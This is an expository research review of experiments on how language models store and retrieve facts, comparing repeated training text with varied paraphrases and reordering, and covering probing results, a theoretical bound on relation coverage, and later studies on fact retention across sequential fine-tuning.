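Replacing pronouns with the person's full name, such as "Anya Briar Forger", raised accuracy on employers from 1.1% to 50.5%, with no other change to the text. Five rewordings that kept the pronouns raised it only to 10.2%. The 41% average across attributes for those rewordings is misleading, because employers were still hard to retrieve and accuracy on the city of work was no better than guessing New York, so the other four attributes must have averaged about 56%. With both the rewordings and the full name, the network got 91.9% of employers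 right, even though the order of the facts never changed.

So reordering isn't strictly necessary for the employer. It matters much more for the city of work, where accuracy was 26.8% with five rewordings and the full name in every sentence, and 98.7% when the sentences were also reordered. The employer determines the city, and in the fixed order the employer always comes first. A network can therefore learn that people at Meta Platforms work in Menlo Park without ever connecting Anya with Menlo Park directly.

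Results on questions that ask for both the employer and the city support this explanation. After training on the reworded, fixed-order biographies with full names, the network could answer "Which company and where did Anya Briar Forger work for?" almost perfectly. When the question asked for the city first, accuracy fell drastically. The weights contained the information needed to name the city, but the network had to write the employer before it could use that information.

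A paraphrase can thus change the wording, change the order or repeat the name. Each of these changes helped on its own, by an amount that depended on the fact. An ordinary paraphrase, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", often makes more than one of them, so we can't tell from the score alone which one helped. In the biographies, order mattered at least as much as wording, so Allen-Zhu and Li recommend that anyone who uses a language model to rewrite training data also ask it to shuffle the sentences.

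### Biographies written by Llama

Template text is stilted, and the results might depend on that, so Allen-Zhu and Li made a second dataset. They gave Llama the attributes of the same 100,000 people and asked for a 50-word biography of each person, repeating the request until the text mentioned all six attributes.

Llama wrote much more natural biographies and added details. For example, one biography gives Nicole Kevin Pratt a husband and three children, and another says that Hunter Bennett Kenny, who was born in 2033, interned for Senator Chuck Schumer. The order of the facts also differs from person to person. Because this text is harder to learn, Allen-Zhu and Li used a larger network, with 302 million parameters, and trained it for 150,000 steps.

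With one Llama-written biography per person, mean accuracy on the held-out people was 10.0%, nearly the same as with templates. Accuracy rose when Llama wrote several biographies of each person, so both results also hold for more realistic text.

The 10.0% also says something about where the variety has to be. Across the dataset as a whole, the Llama biographies are very diverse in wording, order and content, but this didn't help the network answer questions about people with only one biography each. Several descriptions of the same person did help. (There is a partial exception, since a network can also do better on people with one biography if the data include many other people with five.)

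### Other network designs

Allen-Zhu and Li repeated the question-answering experiments with a small network built to the Llama design, with the same number of layers as their GPT-2 network. It started from random weights, so unlike the Llama model that wrote the biographies, it had no prior knowledge. The results were similar on both datasets. For the companion paper, Allen-Zhu and Li also trained networks up to 5.5 times the original size on up to five million biographies, using the GPT-2, Llama and Mistral designs. They found the same patterns on questions that ask for two attributes or for part of one.

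All these networks process text from left to right, so a fixed order might be a special problem for them. Allen-Zhu and Li checked this with a version of GPT-2 in which every token can draw on the words on both sides. They trained it to fill in missing words, as Google did with its BERT model, and ran the training for nearly twice as many steps as for the standard network.

The network that reads in both directions was less sensitive to the order of the facts but not much better at answering questions. It did well on birth dates and majors but poorly on the rest. The network can easily fill in "Bellevue" when the next word is the state abbreviation "WA", so it has little need to connect the city with the person's name. Reading in both directions does not generally remove the need for varied text.

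### A replication with a different measure

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the biography dataset to study how a network's knowledge develops during training. By default, their network has 44 million parameters and their dataset has 64,000 people. They use 25 templates per attribute and repeat the full name in every sentence. They choose the city in the sixth sentence independently of the employer, so the network can't infer Menlo Park from Meta Platforms.

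They also measure knowledge without asking questions. For each person, they hold out five of the 25 templates for every attribute, then give the network biographies of that person written with the held-out templates and check whether it predicts the attributes. The held-out templates differ from person to person, so a phrase such as "holds a degree in" appears in other people's training biographies even if it never appears in this person's. A prediction counts as correct only if every token of the attribute is right.

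This test requires no fine-tuning, so it takes little enough compute to run throughout training. It is also closer to the training text than a question is, because the network only has to continue a statement. Zucchet and colleagues use the score to estimate how well the network would answer questions after fine-tuning, but they do not check this by fine-tuning it on questions.

In an appendix, Zucchet and colleagues test the effect of reducing variation. They trained networks with the sentences in fixed or random order and with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 templates per attribute, trying five learning rates for each combination. They conclude that random order is "crucial" and that some variety in the wording is also needed.

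This supports the earlier result that wording is not the only factor, using a different network, different templates and a different test. However, Zucchet and colleagues found shuffling crucial even though their biographies repeat the full name in every sentence, whereas in the earlier experiments, repeating the name and rewording the text had been enough to retrieve 91.9% of employers in a fixed order. The studies differ in so many respects that the reason is not obvious, but it may be the amount of training. At the default settings of Zucchet and colleagues, the network processes about 32 biographies of each person, compared with about 540 in the earlier study, and a network that is trained less may depend more on varied order.

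Their results also show that a network needs little exposure to each person if the text is varied. Their program draws new templates and a new order each time a person comes up, so exact repeats of a biography are extremely rare. In one run with 83,000 people, the network predicted 97.7% of the attributes correctly after 16,000 training steps, or about 25 biographies per person, calculated from the batch size. Allen-Zhu and Li's largest network processed the same biography of each person 1,350 times and could answer few questions about them. The two tests differ in difficulty, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is very large.

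### Limits of the biography experiments

The main networks are tiny by current standards, and the biographies are their only source of facts. Before a commercial language model is taught a new fact, it has already learned from a huge variety of text how facts about people relate to their names, and it has answered many kinds of questions. It might therefore need fewer versions of a biography than a network that starts from nothing. The failure of GPT-3-175B in the chatbot experiments suggests that size and prior knowledge don't remove the problem, but the figures of 9.7% and 96.6% are specific to the biography experiments.

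The test of recall is also narrow. Every question about a birth city has the same wording, in fine-tuning and in the test, so the 96.6% result doesn't measure how well a network would handle unfamiliar wording. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that a network that gives full birth dates correctly may fail when asked for just the year, even after fine-tuning on questions about other people's birth years. The year comes last in a date like "October 2, 1996", and the network apparently has to write the month and day first.

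Exact-match scoring would count "MIT" as a wrong answer if the dataset has "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". This could lower some of the scores slightly, but it can't explain the failure on the basic dataset, because fine-tuning taught the network to give nearly perfect answers in the same format about the other half of the people.

The scores are easy to interpret because the attributes are independent. A network can't work out Anya's employer from her degree, so if it answers correctly, it must have retrieved the fact. But facts in real documents are rarely independent. A person's major is related to their job, and their birth city is often near their university. The city of work is the only attribute in the main dataset with such a connection, and it also depended most on the order of the sentences. Real text has many more of these connections, so it may give a network many more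 ways to learn a fact from nearby facts instead of from the name.

Accuracy on questions also can't show whether a network lacks a fact or has stored it but can't retrieve it. The networks had stored the biographies in some form, since they could complete them almost without error. Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activations, to find where in the text the information about a person becomes available.

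## Why a single wording leaves a fact hard to retrieve

A network that has memorized Anya Briar Forger's plain biography can predict her employer, but it has only ever had to do so at one point in one text. Leaving out the words in between, the loss at that point is

$$-\log P(\text{employer} \mid \text{name, birth date, birth city, university, major})$$

The loss has no term for the probability of the employer given only the name, so training doesn't require the model to link the two directly.

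The network doesn't need the name to complete a biography, because the other facts identify almost everyone. There are 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 birth cities, which makes about 13.4 million combinations for 100,000 people, so fewer than 1% of them share both with someone else. Adding the university lowers this to about 1 in 40,000. The network can therefore get from "born on October 2, 1996" and "studied at MIT" to "works at Meta", which Allen-Zhu and Li call "flawed logic". This inference can complete the biography, but it can't answer a question that gives only Anya's name.

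Suppose the network trains on five versions of the biography, each giving the facts in a different order. A link from the birth date to Meta helps only in versions where the birth date comes before Meta. The name comes first in all five, so a link from the name lowers the loss in every version.

Shuffling also moves facts next to the name. The employer has a $1 - (5/6)^5$, or about 60%, chance of coming first in at least one of five random orders. This is only an illustration, because coming first is neither necessary nor sufficient for a fact to be retrievable. In the basic dataset the birth date always comes first, yet the network correctly answered only a third of the questions about it. It may have linked the date to the name followed by "was born on" rather than to the name alone.

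### Probing each position in a biography

At every token, each layer of the network computes a list of numbers (768 in GPT-2 small) called a hidden state, and the network uses the last layer's hidden state to predict the next token. A linear classifier scores each possible employer by a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state and picks the employer with the highest score. If the classifier gets the employer right, the employer is "linearly readable", meaning that the hidden state contains that information in an easily accessible form.

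In position probing, Allen-Zhu and Li fed biographies to a pretrained network and read its last-layer hidden states at six positions, each just before one of the facts. In "She originated from Princeton", for example, they read the state at "from". At each position, they used a separate classifier to predict the first token of each fact the biography had not yet stated. They froze the pretrained weights and trained only the classifiers and a small adjustment to how the network represents input tokens. Doubling the rank (roughly, the size) of this adjustment made little difference, so the probe was probably not learning the facts through it.

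When each person had one biography, written in the fixed order, the classifier got 1.2% of employers right just before the birth city, 1.3% before the university and 2.4% before the major. Always guessing the most common answer would score 1.5%. Just before the employer, accuracy rose to 99.5%.

The next table gives the accuracy at the earliest position, before the biography has stated any facts. The exception is the employer figure for a single biography, which comes from the second position.

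| Biographies in the training data | Birth city | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| One, fixed order | 5.9% | 1.2% |
| Five, reworded, fixed order | 44.6% | 5.5% |
| Five, same wording, random orders | 58.0% | 97.0% |
| Five, reworded, fixed order, full name in every sentence | 100% | 98.1% |
| Two, reworded and reordered | 99.9% | 93.3% |
| Five, reworded and reordered | 100% | 99.9% |

After training on five reworded and reordered biographies of a person, the network has every fact about them available almost as soon as it has processed the name. Two such biographies are nearly enough, even though a given fact has only a 31% chance of coming first in at least one of them. So the variation must help in some way besides occasionally putting a fact next to the name.

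The scores don't always rise with the number of versions. In the fixed order, the birth city was readable 70.7% of the time with two rewordings but only 44.6% with five.

The link between a fact and its place in a single text is clearest in the networks trained on one biography per person, with the facts in each biography in their own random order. At the six positions, the probe read the birth city correctly 19%, 23%, 29%, 37%, 53% and 100% of the time. These values are very close to what we would expect if the probe could read the birth city only when it was the next fact due, and otherwise guessed correctly 2.5% of the time. The birth city is due next for one in six people at the first position, for one in five of those whose birth city has not come up yet at the second, and so on, which gives predictions of 19%, 22%, 27%, 35%, 51% and 100%.

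Position probing reads only the last layer, which prepares the next token, so it could miss an employer that the network has stored but doesn't represent there until it is needed. The row with full names partly answers this objection. In those biographies the birth date always comes first, yet the employer, four facts later, is already readable when the birth date is due, so the last layer can evidently contain facts that aren't needed yet. The networks trained on a single biography might still hold the employer in an earlier layer, which these probes did not test.

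### Facts that always come in pairs

The city of work was an exception in the fixed-order biographies with full names. The probe could read it at the first position only 58.8% of the time, compared with 98.1% for the employer. This fits the explanation that the network links the city to the employer rather than to the name.

To test this more closely, Allen-Zhu and Li arranged the six sentences in three pairs. The birth date always came directly before the birth city, the university before the major, and the employer before the city of work. The order of the pairs was random and the wording varied. They measured how well a probe could read each fact depending on which of the other five the biography had already stated. The second fact in a pair was much easier to read once the first had appeared. The effect was weaker but still present with five biographies per person.

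Part of this effect is unavoidable. The two sentences are adjacent, so a network that has just processed the birth date is about to write the birth city, and it will get the city right if it has memorized the text. The birth city was also harder to read earlier on, which is more informative. Varying the wording and shuffling the pairs had not fully linked the city to the name, although applying the same kinds of variation to all six sentences did. A birth city has no logical connection to a birth date, so a fixed order is apparently enough to create the dependence.

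### Probing the name alone

Position probes read the network's hidden states in the middle of a biography, where phrases such as "received mentorship and guidance" might help the network retrieve a fact. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore also gave the network only a person's full name, between start-of-text and end-of-text tokens. They trained a linear classifier to predict each of the six facts from the last layer's hidden state at the end token. They again kept the pretrained weights frozen, except for a small adjustment to the input representations.

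The accuracy of this name-only probe closely tracked accuracy on questions after fine-tuning. When the probe could recover a fact from the name, the fine-tuned network could usually answer the question about it. The same was true of the network that reads text in both directions.

This makes it unlikely that the networks failed because of how the questions were worded or because they had to write out an answer, since the probe involves neither. But the probe and the question test both adapt the network slightly using examples about some people, then test whether it can get from a name to a fact, so we would expect their results to agree. Their agreement shows that the failure is in the step from the name to the fact, but it isn't independent proof that linear readability causes correct answers.

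Allen-Zhu and Li draw the stronger conclusion that fine-tuning on questions may not fix the problem if pretraining has not stored a fact with the name in this way. In support, they report that larger networks and many fine-tuning settings failed to fix it for the biographies.

### A theorem about wordings and questions

Xu and Chen (2025), in *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, prove that varied wording has to help in a very simplified network, which experiments like those above can't do. The proof covers facts of a single type, such as birthplaces. Each pretraining sentence contains some irrelevant context, a subject, a relation phrase such as "was born in" or "hails from", and an answer. A question consists of the subject and a marker for the question format, with no relation phrase.

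Three quantities determine the result:

- $K$ is the number of wordings in which pretraining presents each frequent fact. Rare facts have only one.
- $n$ is the fine-tuning size, meaning the number of frequent facts that have a question in the fine-tuning data.
- $R$ is the number of relation phrases in the whole pool. Each fact draws its phrases from this pool uniformly at random.

Xu and Chen first prove that pretraining brings the loss close to its minimum, so the network has stored the facts. If $n$ is then at least a constant times $R$, the error rate on facts without a question in fine-tuning satisfies

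$$\text{error} \leq R \, e^{-nK^2 / (2R^2)}$$

This holds with high probability when fine-tuning adjusts all the weights. With low-rank fine-tuning, a simplified relative of LoRA, the required fine-tuning size grows with $R^2$ instead. Conversely, if the average number of fine-tuning facts that use each relation phrase, $nK/R$, is below a certain constant, the error can stay above a fixed positive level however well the network has stored the facts.

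Fine-tuning has to connect the question format to the phrases under which the network stored its facts. Xu and Chen call this "relation covering", and the gradients in their proof suggest how it works. In pretraining, a relation phrase always follows a subject, so before fine-tuning the network tends to continue the subject of a question with a phrase such as "hails from". Fine-tuning on a question makes the phrases linked to that subject less likely and the answer more likely. If none of the facts used in fine-tuning were learned with "hails from", the network may still produce that phrase when asked about someone whose birthplace it learned in those words.

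Suppose there are 50 phrases and 100 facts with questions. The probability that all 100 facts miss a given phrase is

$$\left(1 - \frac{K}{50}\right)^{100}$$

With one wording per fact, the chance of missing a given phrase is about 13%, so fine-tuning misses between six and seven of the 50 phrases on average. With five wordings per fact, the chance is less than 0.003%, and fine-tuning will almost certainly touch every phrase. But the theorem requires more than touching each phrase once. Lowering the error bound to 1% with 50 phrases would take about 42,600 questions at $K = 1$ but only about 1,700 at $K = 5$. Because $K$ is squared in the formula, using five wordings lowers the bound as much as using 25 times as many questions.

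In Xu and Chen's experiments with their one-layer network and a 12-layer GPT-2, accuracy rose with $K$ and with the number of questions, and fell as the pool of phrases grew. More wordings and more questions also helped a GPT-2 that they pretrained on sentences about films and their directors. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, on questions about capitals. It answered 26% of unseen questions correctly after fine-tuning on places with many Wikipedia page views, and 21% after fine-tuning on places with few. This result is weaker support because page views only roughly indicate how many wordings a model has read.

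The proof relies on strong assumptions. The network has one layer, ignores word order and keeps part of its weights fixed in a convenient pattern. The vectors representing the subjects, phrases and answers are all at right angles to one another, which requires at least as many dimensions as there are subjects. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, too few for the 100,000 people in the biography dataset.

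Those biographies also suggest that poor coverage is not the main problem there. With about 50 templates per fact and questions about 50,000 people, each template has around 1,000 fine-tuning facts even at $K = 1$. The formula would then allow an error of at most 0.2%, but the actual networks got nearly everything wrong except birth dates. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since the networks don't meet its assumptions. The important difference is probably that the theorem's sentences contain no other facts about the subject, so a network has no birth date or university to use as a shortcut. The theorem explains how fine-tuning on questions about some facts can make others retrievable once the network has linked each fact to its subject, but not why that link fails to form.

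### Co-occurrence and factual association

Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) offer a different explanation in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*. They argue that a model trained on an explicit statement such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton", even in many different wordings, mostly learns that these words appear together. This is enough for it to predict "Copperton" without learning how the city and the country are related.

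The experiment used 20 invented pairs of facts about countries, their capitals and the animals the capitals are famous for. One training set stated each fact directly in 10 different wordings. The other stated each fact only indirectly, through a temporary attribute such as a colour. For example, a passage might say that Northbridge is red and Copperton is green, and then that the capital of Andoria is green. The passage also mentions other cities, so Copperton appears with Andoria no more often than they do.

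Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 3 8B, then compared the probability it gave "Copperton" after "The capital city of Andoria is" and after "The capital city of Andoria is not". After training on the explicit statements, the model gave almost identical probabilities, with a log ratio of 0.003. After training on the colour passages, the log ratio was 3.4. The model answered direct questions perfectly after either kind of training, but its results on harder questions differed greatly between the two.

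| Test (LLaMA 3 8B) | Explicit statements | Colour passages |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 100% | 100% |
| Multiple choice | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Reverse question | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Question that also needs common sense | 65.0% | 84.0% |
| Two-hop question | 38.8% | 92.5% |

On some commonsense questions, such as which of two cities' famous animals runs faster, guessing would be right half the time, so 65% is a poor score. LLaMA 3 70B and Gemma 7B showed broadly the same pattern. On real facts recently added to Wikipedia, the colour passages raised LLaMA 3 8B's accuracy on multi-hop questions from 61.3% to 74.6%.

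The training objective can explain much of this. To predict "green" after "The capital city of Andoria is colored in", a model has to know which city is the capital and then look up that city's colour in the passage. It can reliably lower its loss on "green" only by using the fact about the capital. No explicit statement of that fact, in any of the 10 wordings, requires the model to use it.

The comparison changes several things at once, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from removing the co-occurrence. The colour passages mention the city before the country, which may help with reverse questions, and their randomly chosen extra cities add variety. They also give the model practice at combining a stored fact with another piece of information, as the two-hop questions require.

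Zhang and colleagues also tested where the network stores the two kinds of knowledge by resetting the fine-tuned weights to their original values, layer by layer. After training on explicit statements, correct answers to direct questions depended mainly on the middle layers, while multiple-choice accuracy depended on the lowest third. They then trained a model on the explicit statements, reset the upper two-thirds of its layers, and trained it on the same statements again. LLaMA 3 8B's two-hop accuracy rose from 38.8% to 51.2% without any new text. Fine-tuning only the lowest third from the beginning barely helped. The researchers' explanation is that co-occurrence is then stored in the lower layers, so it is usually found in the middle layers but isn't confined to them.

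### Active and inert facts

The evidence that facts need to be linearly readable comes from small networks trained on invented people. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, tested a related idea on 11 pretrained models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, using facts learned in pretraining. They distinguish active facts, which help a model generalize when it learns something new, from inert facts, which the model can recall but which don't help it generalize in a given task.

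Their method takes a real-world relation, such as the one between a place and its continent, and replaces each answer with an arbitrary label. Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They fine-tuned a model on the new labels for some places, presented as emblems in a fictional book, without mentioning the continents. A model that has learned that Paris goes with "crab" should also choose "crab" for Munich, but only if it uses the fact that both are in Europe.

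Before fine-tuning the model, Mehri and Schütze measured how well a linear probe could read the original answer from the model's hidden state at the last token of the place name. They repeated the experiment for 70 relations. Within each model, the probe's accuracy had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.92 with how well the new labels generalized to held-out subjects, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The model's ability to recall the original relation correlated less strongly with generalization, at 0.63 to 0.74, and at only 0.40 to 0.58 when they held the probe's accuracy constant.

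The probe also helped predict individual mistakes. If a model wrongly gave Munich the label "zebra", Mehri and Schütze translated this back to "Asia" and checked whether Asia was among the probe's top three answers for Munich. They divided the credit for each error among several possible explanations. The probe's top three answers received 21.5% of the credit, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the wrong answers among subjects. The model's own top three answers received 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling. Most errors remain unexplained, but the probe's answers explain more of them than the model's own answers do.

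Like the biography experiments, these results indicate that a model can store a fact in its weights, and even recall it easily, without storing it in a form that supports further learning. They are correlations, however, and Mehri and Schütze did not vary how many wordings of a fact a model was trained on. Their test also depends on groups of subjects that share an answer. A probe may decode continents easily because the model represents European cities similarly in general, not because it has stored each city's continent in a particular way. Only the experiments on small biography networks provide experimental support for the idea that varied wording makes facts linearly readable, and so usable.

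### How the accounts apply to the chatbots

The flawed logic that models learned from the biographies can't explain why GPT-3-175B failed to act as Pangolin after training on copies of a single sentence, because "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" contains no other facts that could serve as a shortcut. The more general argument from the training objective still applies. The model only had to predict "German" after one string of words, and another copy of the sentence adds nothing new to predict. This explains why repetition helped so little, but not why some models could state a chatbot's task and still not perform it.

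The co-occurrence account best fits that gap. A model that has learned only that "Pangolin" and "German" go together could say that Pangolin speaks German and still reply as Pangolin in English. Word co-occurrence might also be enough to produce Quokka's fixed phrase. The good scores as Raccoon and Aardvark are harder to explain this way, because those models had trained on explicit descriptions and still applied the rules. They had also trained on demonstrations, which may have taught them to use descriptions in a way that explicit statements alone do not. A direct test would compare the probability of "German" after "Pangolin answers in" and after "Pangolin does not answer in".

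Xu and Chen's theorem may explain why demonstrations helped only when combined with paraphrases. Only three chatbots had demonstrations, so if each was described in a single wording, training could connect the demonstrated behaviour to at most three wordings. With 300 paraphrases per chatbot, it could connect the behaviour to far more. The theorem applies only by analogy, because the models learned the descriptions and demonstrations together, not in separate stages.

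No one has tested whether a linear probe can read the chatbots' tasks from the model's activations, and the original dataset isn't suitable for testing this. A probe has to be trained on some chatbots and tested on others with the same tasks, but each of the ten chatbots in the dataset has a different task. An experiment would need many invented chatbots for each task, some described in a single wording and others in several.

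## Repetition and variation compared in later experiments

A model in use will usually have to learn more than one fact, so O'Neill and colleagues compared repetition with variation just after a model had learned an invented fact and again after it had learned a series of others. Neither of the 2023 studies had taught its models further facts.

### The same number of steps on one fact

O'Neill and colleagues taught 247 facts to Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba with four billion parameters, and repeated the comparison on the eight-billion-parameter version. Most of the facts contradict common knowledge, such as the claim that Zorvathine melts in the cold. Each fact got 24 training steps, with one example per step. The repetition condition used the same statement every time, in one of two fixed formats, while the variation condition used 24 different examples. In both conditions, each example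 paired a prompt with a response, and only the response counted towards the loss.

Before training, Qwen3-4B answered 4% of the test questions correctly under lenient grading. It answered 91% correctly when the prompt included the fact, so the questions are hard to guess but manageable with the fact available.

Lenient accuracy was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict accuracy after repetition, but only 3 to 4 points higher after variation. These gaps were similar for both model sizes with LoRA and for the smaller model with full fine-tuning.

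The difference came from the application, composition and counterfactual questions. A model trained on copies may have learned to do little more than repeat the training sentence whenever a prompt mentions Zorvathine. That sentence is a good answer to a recall or paraphrase question, so reciting it loses points under strict grading only on the harder questions.

### More repetition and plainer variation

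O'Neill and colleagues increased the repetition from 24 steps to 192, in case 24 had been too few. The model still did well on recall and paraphrase questions but showed no consistent improvement on the other three types. This was a single training run, though its result agrees with the 300-copy test on GPT-3-175B.

A more serious worry is that the 24 varied examples include questions, consequences and contrasts as well as rewordings. The contrasts are similar to the counterfactual test questions. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the training examples and the test questions in separate calls, but the training examples could still contain conclusions much like the ones the fine-tuned model was tested on.

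O'Neill and colleagues checked this by training on 24 different prompts that only asked the model to recall or restate the fact. They tested 32 facts with three random seeds, using 192 steps per fact in both conditions. The gap between lenient and strict accuracy was 27.4 points after repetition and 5.4 points after training on the varied prompts. Varied prompts can evidently close most of the gap without including worked consequences.

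But the plainer examples were still prompts with answers. Answering many different prompts about Zorvathine might itself teach a model to fit its response to the question, so the result doesn't show that 24 reworded statements in running text would work equally well. The gap is also an imperfect measure, because a model that failed every question under both kinds of grading would have a gap of zero. We can rule this out in the main comparison, because strict accuracy on the harder questions was higher after variation, but O'Neill and colleagues report only the gap for the control.

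### Twenty facts in succession

To test retention, O'Neill and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B twenty facts one after another. After each fact they merged the LoRA update into the model's weights, then trained a new update for the next fact. At the end they asked the model about the first nineteen facts again, leaving out the counterfactual questions.

Strict accuracy on the earlier facts was 1% with repetition throughout and 46% with varied examples throughout. The figures for a second set of invented facts were 2.9% and 36.8%, and accuracy was higher with variation for every seed at every point measured.

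The varied prompts alone don't account for the 46%. O'Neill and colleagues also tried distillation with the same 24 prompts per fact. In this method, a copy of the model with the fact in its prompt acts as a teacher, and a student without the fact learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Retention was 13% when the teacher wrote the training answers in advance, and 27% or 31%, depending on the loss, when the student wrote its own. Direct training on varied answers did better than all of these.

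Another possibility was that successive updates overwrite each other because they change the same directions in the weights. A penalty that pushed each new update away from the earlier ones raised the score on application and composition questions only from 44.4% to 46.7%. But the updates barely overlapped even without the penalty (0.0076 on a scale from 0 to 1), so there was little overlap to remove.

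### The wording of the later facts

When every fact is taught the same way, it isn't clear whether varied paraphrases protect the fact they describe or do less damage to other facts. O'Neill and colleagues separated these effects by teaching one original fact through either repetition or varied paraphrases, then teaching the same ten later facts by either method. They did this for 24 original facts, with three seeds each. The table gives strict accuracy on the original fact after the later facts were taught.

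| Original fact taught by | Later facts taught by repetition | Later facts taught by varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Teaching the later facts with varied examples instead of repetition raised retention of the original fact by 37.6 points on average (95% confidence interval 28.9 to 46.3). Making the same switch for the original fact changed its retention by −2.4 points (−9.2 to 4.1), so there may be no effect. Writing 24 variations of an important fact would not have protected it from ten later facts taught by repetition.

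The 47.8% is the most surprising number in the table. Those original facts had no varied examples of their own, yet the model answered about as many questions on them as on the facts that did. Perhaps the model had stored the original facts in a usable form from the start, and later practice on other facts taught it to answer questions instead of reciting the training sentence. This is a guess, because the overall score doesn't separate answers that required using a fact from those that required only recalling it. Still, the result suggests that part of what a model learns from varied examples isn't specific to the fact they describe.

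Update size also confounds the comparison. Taking 24 steps on one sentence changes the weights more than taking 24 steps on different examples, presumably because the steps on one sentence all push in much the same direction. Earlier research has found that forgetting increases with the distance an update moves the model. O'Neill and colleagues did not control for this and say that varied examples may preserve earlier facts partly because they produce smaller updates. An obvious control would be to repeat one sentence at a lower learning rate, tuned to move the weights as far as the varied examples do.

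### Facts that remain likely but go unused

After training on twenty repeated facts, the model failed every question about an earlier fact in 54 cases, counting each fact once per seed. For each case, O'Neill and colleagues measured the log-probability the model still assigned to a standard statement of the fact, on a scale where 0 was the value before training on that fact and 1 was the value just afterwards. The median was 0.69, so the model typically kept about two-thirds of the increase even though it could no longer answer any of the questions.

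Of the 327 wrong answers in these cases, 225 contained material from a fact the model had learned later. For example, a model asked about Zorvathine might answer with a sentence about another invention. This fits the idea that repetition teaches a model to produce one sentence almost regardless of the question, and that each new sentence displaces the last.

General damage to the model is a competing explanation. After the model was taught twenty facts with varied examples, its accuracy on 100 unrelated questions, mostly school mathematics and general knowledge, fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. When the researchers put each learned fact back into the prompt, the model answered 77.4% of the application and composition questions about it, so it could still reason with most facts it was given. These checks used models trained on varied examples, so they don't show how much general damage repetition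 did.

The surviving likelihood is also not proof that a model could recover the fact, because it was measured on only one statement per fact. O'Neill and colleagues did not try to decode the forgotten answers from the model's hidden states.

### Copies and paraphrases during pretraining

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) measured only likelihood, and their results were less favourable to paraphrases. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, they took partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model whose training data is also public, and continued pretraining exactly as before, except that they added passages about invented things, such as the Zorgon-Calidus government of Mars.

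Each passage appeared ten times, once every 100 steps, either as an identical copy or in a new paraphrase by GPT-4. In between, the model trained on its ordinary data, with about four million tokens per step. The researchers tracked the log-probability of a short target phrase in test sentences that came directly from the passage, reworded it, or combined information from several of its sentences.

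Every exposure raised the log-probability, which then fell until the next one. Copies raised it more than paraphrases did, even for sentences that were reworded or that combined information. But the model lost the gains from copies faster, and 1,000 steps after the injections ended, the log-probabilities in the two conditions were similar.

Let $R(t)$ be the share of the gain that remains $t$ steps after its peak. Chang and colleagues found that it falls roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of time:

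$$R(t_2) - R(t_1) \approx -a \log_{10}\frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

With $a = 0.25$, the model loses a quarter of the original gain between steps 100 and 1,000, and another quarter by step 10,000. The table gives $a$ for the seven-billion-parameter OLMo, with copies before the slash and paraphrases after it.

| Test sentence | After 500 billion tokens | After 1.5 trillion tokens | After 500 billion tokens, small batches |
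|---|---|---|---|
| From the passage | 0.25 / 0.21 | 0.20 / 0.18 | 0.31 / 0.31 |
| Reworded | 0.25 / 0.23 | 0.21 / 0.21 | 0.29 / 0.32 |
| Combining information | 0.20 / 0.15 | 0.16 / 0.19 | 0.26 / 0.26 |

The advantage of paraphrases is small and inconsistent. It appears in the first column and in a still earlier version of the model. It mostly disappears in the second column, where the model remembers copies longer than paraphrases for the sentences that combine information. It also disappears when each training step uses 128 sequences of text instead of 2,048. A one-billion-parameter OLMo at about the same stage as the model in the first column forgot paraphrased passages slightly faster than copied ones on two of the three tests.

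Each condition also used its own 40 passages, so some of these differences may be due to some passages being easier to learn than others. A better comparison would have trained one model on copies of a passage and an otherwise identical model on paraphrases of the same passage.

### Likelihood and generated answers

Chang and colleagues measured changes in log-probability and did not test whether the model could answer questions. If training raises the probability of a phrase from one in 10,000 to one in 100, its log-probability rises by about 4.6, a large gain on their scale, but the model would still almost never write the phrase. In the Qwen3 results, a fact likewise kept much of its added likelihood while the model failed to answer any questions about it.

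The choice of target phrases also favours copies, because every target for the first two kinds of test comes word for word from the original passage. For example, a test sentence about political reform on Mars has to end with "Zorgon's leadership". The one paraphrase of this passage that Chang and colleagues print conveys the reform but omits that phrase and three of the passage's other four targets. A model trained on ten copies has seen the exact target ten times, while a model trained on paraphrases may have seen it only occasionally. Despite this disadvantage, paraphrases drew level by the end.

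Even the reworded test sentences are statements that contain the names and the subject matter, so they are much closer to the training text than the question about the Zorvathine vessel is to the statement about the metal. Likelihood shows well how a model gains and loses information at each step of training, but generated answers are better evidence of whether it can use a fact, and they favour variation much more clearly.

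### Exposures and batch size

The experiments also differ in how they repeated the text. OLMo was trained on each passage ten times, with millions of tokens of other text in between, whereas Qwen3 was trained on a single fact for 24 consecutive steps. Repetition should do much more harm in the Qwen3 experiment.

*Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) reports that repeating a source text improved performance for about 20 exposures, after which performance levelled off and then fell sharply. With nine paraphrases, performance kept improving until about 40 exposures. This longer improvement occurred only in models with at least seven billion parameters. In a one-billion-parameter model, paraphrases slightly reduced performance.

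Batch size also affected the result. With 256 sequences per step, repetition nearly matched the nine paraphrases on questions that require inference. The proposed reason is that larger batches mix more general text into each step, which limits overfitting much as paraphrases do. But larger batches did almost nothing to help models learn the facts themselves from repeated text, though paraphrases did help the larger models learn them at small batch sizes.

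So the ten exposures in OLMo were probably too few for copies to do much damage. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* suggests that smaller batches should increase the advantage of paraphrases, and the small number of exposures could also explain why they didn't in OLMo. The Qwen3 experiments, with a batch size of one, are close to the worst case for repetition. Mixing ordinary text into the training data might preserve far more than 1% of earlier facts without paraphrases, but O'Neill and colleagues did not test this.

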